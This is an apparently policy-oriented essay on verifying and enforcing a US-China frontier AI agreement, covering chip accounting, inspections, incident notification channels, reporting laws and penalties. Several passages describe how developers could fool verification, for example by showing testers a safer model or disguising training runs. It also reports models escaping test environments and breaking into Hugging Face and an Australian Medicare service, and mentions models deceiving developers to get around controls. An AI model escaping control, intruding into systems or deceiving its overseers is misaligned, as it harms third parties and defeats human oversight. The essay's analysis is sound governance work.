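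The United States has made a damaging mistake of this kind before. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him under partial house arrest for five years. It let him go in 1955, during talks with China in Geneva, and he later led the Chinese missile programme.

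A better policy would restrict access by job rather than nationality. Very few employees need to copy a frontier model's weights, and those few should be vetted individually, work in pairs and have every transfer logged. These controls would apply to citizens too, and they address the way people steal. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, had uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year before the company noticed.

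## Checking company compliance and passing on warnings

A government sees far less of what an AI developer is doing than the developer's own security staff, and even they can miss a thief for a year. A foreign government sees less still. An agreement on frontier AI therefore requires that Washington be able to find out what American companies do, and that Beijing have some reason to believe what Washington reports about them. The same applies to Chinese companies, with the roles reversed.

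### How companies and governments could cheat

A company can cheat without its government's knowledge. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. Regulators approved the cars, and the company admitted the fraud in 2015 only after university researchers had measured the exhaust on the road. An AI developer could give officials a cautious version of a model to test and then sell a different one, or record a training run as computing used to serve customers. Its government would then unknowingly pass a false report to the other side.

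Governments can also help hide violations. Soon after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug enterprise that hid an enormous weapons programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes and defected in 1989. With AI, a military model might be trained in a data centre that the operator lists as commercial, or officials might warn a developer before inspectors arrive.

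American inspectors with the power to demand records could catch an American company cheating without the government's involvement. But they would not help Beijing if their superiors were part of the scheme. Beijing would then need its own inspectors, spies or an insider willing to talk.

### What a company would have to open

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how to locate AI chips, rule out large training runs and confirm test results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking: features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Both papers assume that a determined state is trying to cheat, so a method that fails their standard might still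 catch a company acting alone.

| Method | What the company opens | Secrets most at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Planned runs, chip counts, test results | Size and timing of the next model | Ready once a law requires them |
| Site inspection | Buildings and chip inventory | Capacity, layout, other customers | Ready if inspectors can get in |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Training methods | Ready, but reliability unclear |
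| Power sensors and repeated samples of work | Power records, plus code and data for each sample | Code, data and weights | Needs research and secure sites |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips | Almost anything the chips exchange | Needs development |
| Limits on connections between chips | Cabling, but no code | Very little | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Features inside chips | Records of what each chip ran | Potentially everything on the chip | Not yet secure against a state |

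Declarations are cheap, and they turn silence into a lie that somebody can later prove. They can also reveal surprisingly little. On the first day of a 45-day test, a developer could give officials a cryptographic hash of its model, a short string of characters computed from the weights. Changing a single weight changes the string, but nobody can work back from the string to the weights. After the release, an inspector could compute the hash again inside the data centre and see whether customers were getting the model that officials had tested. (Developers update their models constantly, so the agreement would have to specify how large a change requires a new test.)

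Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to detect any being removed. They would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings, because few factories make advanced chips, while several modest sites could train a model together.

A data centre can switch from training a model to answering customers before an inspector arrives, without leaving the kind of residue a chemical plant does. Site visits are therefore good for finding undeclared chips but poor for finding undeclared training. Managed access, the Chemical Weapons Convention's way of protecting secrets, would work fairly well for counting chips but badly for inspecting the code running on them.

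Both studies suggest looking for hidden training by accounting for chip time. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors check whether the unexplained time is enough for a forbidden run. A site with 25,000 Nvidia H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 120 days, and a run of 10^25 operations needs about 7 million. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of the records, only 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, which is too few for such a run. But two such sites leave 7.2 million, which is enough, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across all the chips a company owns or rents.

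The operator could also falsify the records. If it disguised the whole run as customer service, about a tenth of the site's recorded work would be false. Inspectors who reran 30 equal blocks of work chosen at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of hitting at least one false block. But they would need the company's code and data, and customers' questions for any customer service work. Scher and Thiergart would rerun the work in a data centre that both countries trust, which they admit is "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that nobody yet has good tests for code and data that a cheat has designed to pass such a check.

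Limiting the connections between chips avoids most of this. Training needs chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering a customer mostly means sending out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would check the hardware without needing to see any code. But a developer could no longer move those chips to training when customer demand fell.

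Chips could also supply data about themselves. One proposal is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it answers a signal from a server at a known place. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and answers from elsewhere. A larger difficulty is that governments would have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Beijing is unlikely to rely on data from American chips, or Washington on data from Huawei's.

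Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and a hidden training run on thousands of chips would involve engineers who could reveal it. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to work. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Experience in Iraq supports their caution. When UN inspectors returned in 2002, many scientists refused to speak without an official or a tape recorder present. A Chinese engineer who needs state approval to travel might be no freer to talk, and an American engineer would worry about trade secret law.

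Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden run. If they were independent, their combined chance would be about 66 per cent. But a team of 20 loyal engineers might defeat all three at once, which would bring the combined chance closer to 30 per cent.

Companies have good reason to prefer the technical methods, which could eventually check a claim without exposing a secret. Governments that want an agreement sooner have to ask for more access instead. Any agreement in the next year or so would realistically have to rely on declarations, chip counts and interviews by each country's own officials, and a few joint visits as a trial. These checks would probably catch a careless company, and would make a dishonest one involve more people in its lie. They would do little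 to reassure Beijing about a secret project backed by the American government, or Washington about one backed by the Chinese government. Governments should therefore hold off on any promise that is safe only if no such projects exist.

Baker and colleagues also warn that even a perfect check of whether a company follows a rule doesn't show that the rule reduces the danger. Inspectors might confirm that a company tested its model for exactly 45 days, but the test could still be bad.

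### What the September agreement left open

Incident warnings need less verification than limits on training, because each government mainly has to pass on what it knows. Bessent's September proposal covered AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). According to Stanciuc, Bessent presented it as a line of communication, not a treaty. Nikkei had reported that the Americans would also ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the two governments announced no such plan that week.

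The announcement was brief. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text has "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term, so the difference may be only a preference in wording. But if American officials ever take SI to mean just the most advanced systems, the two sides will disagree about which incidents the channel covers. The proposal's condition about national security is also missing from the announcement.

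In his November speech, Bessent described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). It is unclear which incidents would count as involving a country's own models. If criminals run a downloaded copy of Moonshot's Kimi on a rented server in Texas, it is hard to say whether Beijing should warn Washington, or would even know. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports, so the question is already a practical one.

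Neither government has publicly said what counts as a serious incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical accident as an attack, according to a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argument by Christopher LaRoche that EconoTimes cites. The summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A report that an AI system had broken into a naval computer might belong on either line, so officials need to decide beforehand which to use.

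Older agreements address some of these problems. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the Chernobyl accident for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notification. It covers accidents at facilities belonging to a state or to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", so the duty to notify extends to privately owned facilities. A state must give notice "forthwith" of a release that may cross a border and could matter to another country's radiological safety.

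"Could matter" still leaves room for argument. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks handle this better. Officials answer four questions, including whether an outbreak is serious and whether it might spread abroad, and must notify the WHO within 24 hours if at least two answers are yes. An AI version might ask:

- Did the model act outside its developer's control?
- Did it reach computers in the other country, or could it have?
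- Could somebody mistake what it did for a government's attack?
- Do models that are still in use have the same weakness?

Two yes answers would require a notice. The two governments would receive some trivial notices, but they could tolerate those more easily than missing an important one.

The usual model for staffing is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) recommends following this model while avoiding its limitations. The American centre, in the State Department, works around the clock and exchanges mostly routine, formatted messages. In 2013 the two countries agreed to use the link for cyber incidents too, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to deliver a warning to Russia against interfering in the presidential election, though a communication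 line can guarantee only that a message arrives.

China has sometimes not answered, as when it refused a call between the American and Chinese defence ministers after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI agreement should at least require the receiving side to acknowledge a message within an hour and put an engineer on the line. It should also provide that a notice is not an admission of fault, because otherwise lawyers in both capitals will want to rewrite every notice.

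### From a laboratory to the other capital

No US federal law requires a developer to report an AI incident, so federal officials would depend on voluntary reports or on laws that serve other purposes.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI safety law | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours, to a suitable authority | In force since 1 January 2026 |
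| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay". A code of practice allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Duty in force since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |

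In a hypothetical accident, an American developer's model escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a port operator in Ningbo at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The developer's staff aren't watching closely over the weekend and notice at 9 a.m. on Monday. The table below compares a developer that calls CAISI within a day with one that takes the full 15 days California allows. The other intervals are guesses, and probably optimistic.

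| Step | Prompt developer: time since the break-in | Slow developer: time since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice | 55 hours | 55 hours |
| Engineers confirm where the model went | 67 hours | 6 days |
| Company tells a government | 79 hours (CAISI) | 17 days (California) |
| California tells Washington | Not needed | 20 days |
| Federal agencies agree on a message | 91 hours | 24 days |
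| Beijing receives it | 92 hours | 24 days |

Even the prompt developer's warning takes almost four days, and more than half of that passes before anyone notices the problem. Better monitoring would save more time than a shorter legal deadline. For the slow developer, most of the delay comes from the time the statute allows for reporting, and then from waiting for California's office to share the report with the federal government. That may never happen, because the office is allowed to share reports but doesn't have to.

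Meanwhile, the port operator may have noticed the intruder on Saturday. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have four. Chinese officials could therefore spend days examining a break-in from an American address before Washington hears of it. They might have much less time in a military case. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that experts in both countries warn that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

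No company report will arrive in minutes, so in such cases the channel has to let one government question the other directly. Beijing would describe what it sees and ask whether it is American, and Washington would call every frontier developer's duty officer at once. Having a named contact at each company matters more here than any deadline. The experts also propose human control over consequential cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. That would help too, because an attack without human approval would then more likely be an accident.

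Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the answer, since a government that had ordered the attack would also say that a private model had escaped. Washington could make its denial more credible by sending information that helps the victim and that an attacker would not usually give away, such as the addresses the model was using and the passwords it had stolen. The message should leave out how the model got in, at least until software makers have fixed the flaw, because a full account would show others how to repeat the attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, similarly suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information.

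Congress could shorten the slow route by requiring one report to a federal desk within 24 hours. The states could accept the same report, as California's law already allows when a federal rule is equivalent. Until then, the written promise that Treasury could seek from the five developers working with CAISI would achieve much of the same result.

### Whether the summer's escapes would have counted

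In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also said that in June, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records.

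California's law might not have required a report of either OpenAI case. It covers a loss of control or a theft of weights only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could dispute whether any of these conditions was met. The law's 10^26 threshold also excludes most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, regardless of how they behave.

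The European code seems to fit better, because a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. But a developer could dispute whether the duty covers a model it hasn't yet put on the European market.

Bessent's original proposal for the channel would probably have excluded both incidents, at least for China. A break-in at Hugging Face isn't obviously a threat to Chinese national security, and the Medicare case was a matter for the Australian government. The wording "serious incidents involving its models" would cover both much more easily. Under the four questions above, both should have led to a notice. The models were out of their developer's control, and one that could enter an Australian government service could presumably have entered a Chinese one. China also had a more direct interest in the Hugging Face break-in,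 since many Chinese developers publish their models there.

Sending that notice would have embarrassed Washington, and officials might well have decided that the incident was over and best left alone. But if a channel is used only to warn of disasters, its staff will have had no practice when one happens.

### Why a company might keep quiet

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed incidents that the law may not have required them to report. That counts against the most cynical view of developers, although a victim like Hugging Face could have gone public first. An escape that harmed nobody outside the company would be a harder test of its willingness to disclose, because only the company would know about it.

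Companies have strong financial reasons not to report incidents. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so a 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders $11 billion, while California's maximum fine is $1 million. A report might also become evidence in a customer's lawsuit or reveal to a competitor how the company trains its models. A developer that knows the US government will forward its report to China also has a reason to describe the incident vaguely.

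Uber concealed a breach altogether. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000, had them sign confidentiality agreements and did not disclose the breach for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the US states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Personal liability probably deters executives more than a fine their company can easily pay.

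Punishment alone can also discourage people from looking for problems. American aviation has a gentler system, which since 1976 has let pilots report their own mistakes to NASA. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Similarly, a 2022 federal law requires companies to report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure but bars the use of those reports against them in court.

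An AI reporting law could combine these ideas. If a developer reported an incident within 24 hours, nobody could use the report itself in a lawsuit, and officials would remove trade secrets before telling Beijing. A developer that hid the incident would lose this protection, and the executives responsible could face prosecution. The protection should not override securities law, so investors would still learn of anything important. Employees who report a cover-up also need protection, which current whistleblower laws only partly provide.

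### After a company breaks the deal

When a company breaks the rules, its own government should act first. If an American developer releases a model on day 31 of a 45-day test, Washington should tell Beijing before the press reports it, have the model taken offline until the test is finished, and share the results of its investigation. At present, Washington could easily tell Beijing, but it could take the other two steps only with the company's cooperation or another strained use of export law. Beijing could order a Chinese developer to withdraw a model the same day, unless the developer had already published the weights.

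The penalty for releasing a model early has to remove the profit from doing so. If a new model earns $6 billion in 45 days, as assumed earlier, releasing it 14 days early is worth about $1.9 billion. A company would fight a fine of that size in court for years. A simpler penalty would make the company wait an extra 14 days to release its next model. Its competitors would get back roughly the time they had lost, and nobody would have to calculate damages.

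The other government has fewer good choices. If Washington did everything it had promised and the company deceived it anyway, Beijing may have no breach by a state to respond to. It could still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing licences. If Washington itself was at fault, international law would let Beijing suspend some of its own obligations in response, in proportion to the injury and after asking the United States to comply. A serious enough breach of a binding treaty would let Beijing suspend or end the whole agreement.

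Retaliating in kind, as countries usually do in trade disputes, works badly for safety promises. If China responded to one untested American model by releasing an untested model of its own, both countries would be worse off. The agreement should list other responses in advance, such as an extra inspection, a longer test for the offending company or a temporary loss of chip licences. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement that works through monitoring equipment, so that one government could not switch off the other's data centres over a disputed reading.

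Washington can put pressure on the AI company responsible for a breach much more easily than Beijing can. Under the November rule, Washington can threaten a Chinese developer's access to rented chips. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so Beijing has no sales to cut off. It would have to put pressure on the American government, or on companies like Apple and Tesla that had nothing to do with the breach. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to insist that governments answer for their companies, and to retaliate outside AI if they don't.

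Most accusations will be less clear than a release on day 31. A power reading might look odd, or an engineer's account might not match a declaration. The Cold War powers took such cases to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum they set up in 1972. The Soviet Union complained there that shelters over American missile silos were blocking the view of its satellites. The United States said the shelters protected construction work from the weather, but it eventually made them smaller and later removed them. A similar forum for AI would need engineers who could call the company concerned during the meeting.

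If the evidence pointed to a company and its government cheating together, the other side would be right to stop relying on that government's declarations. It should still keep the incident channel open, because an accident is more dangerous when each side already suspects the other. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, for example, it said it would keep giving the United States notice of its ballistic missile launches.
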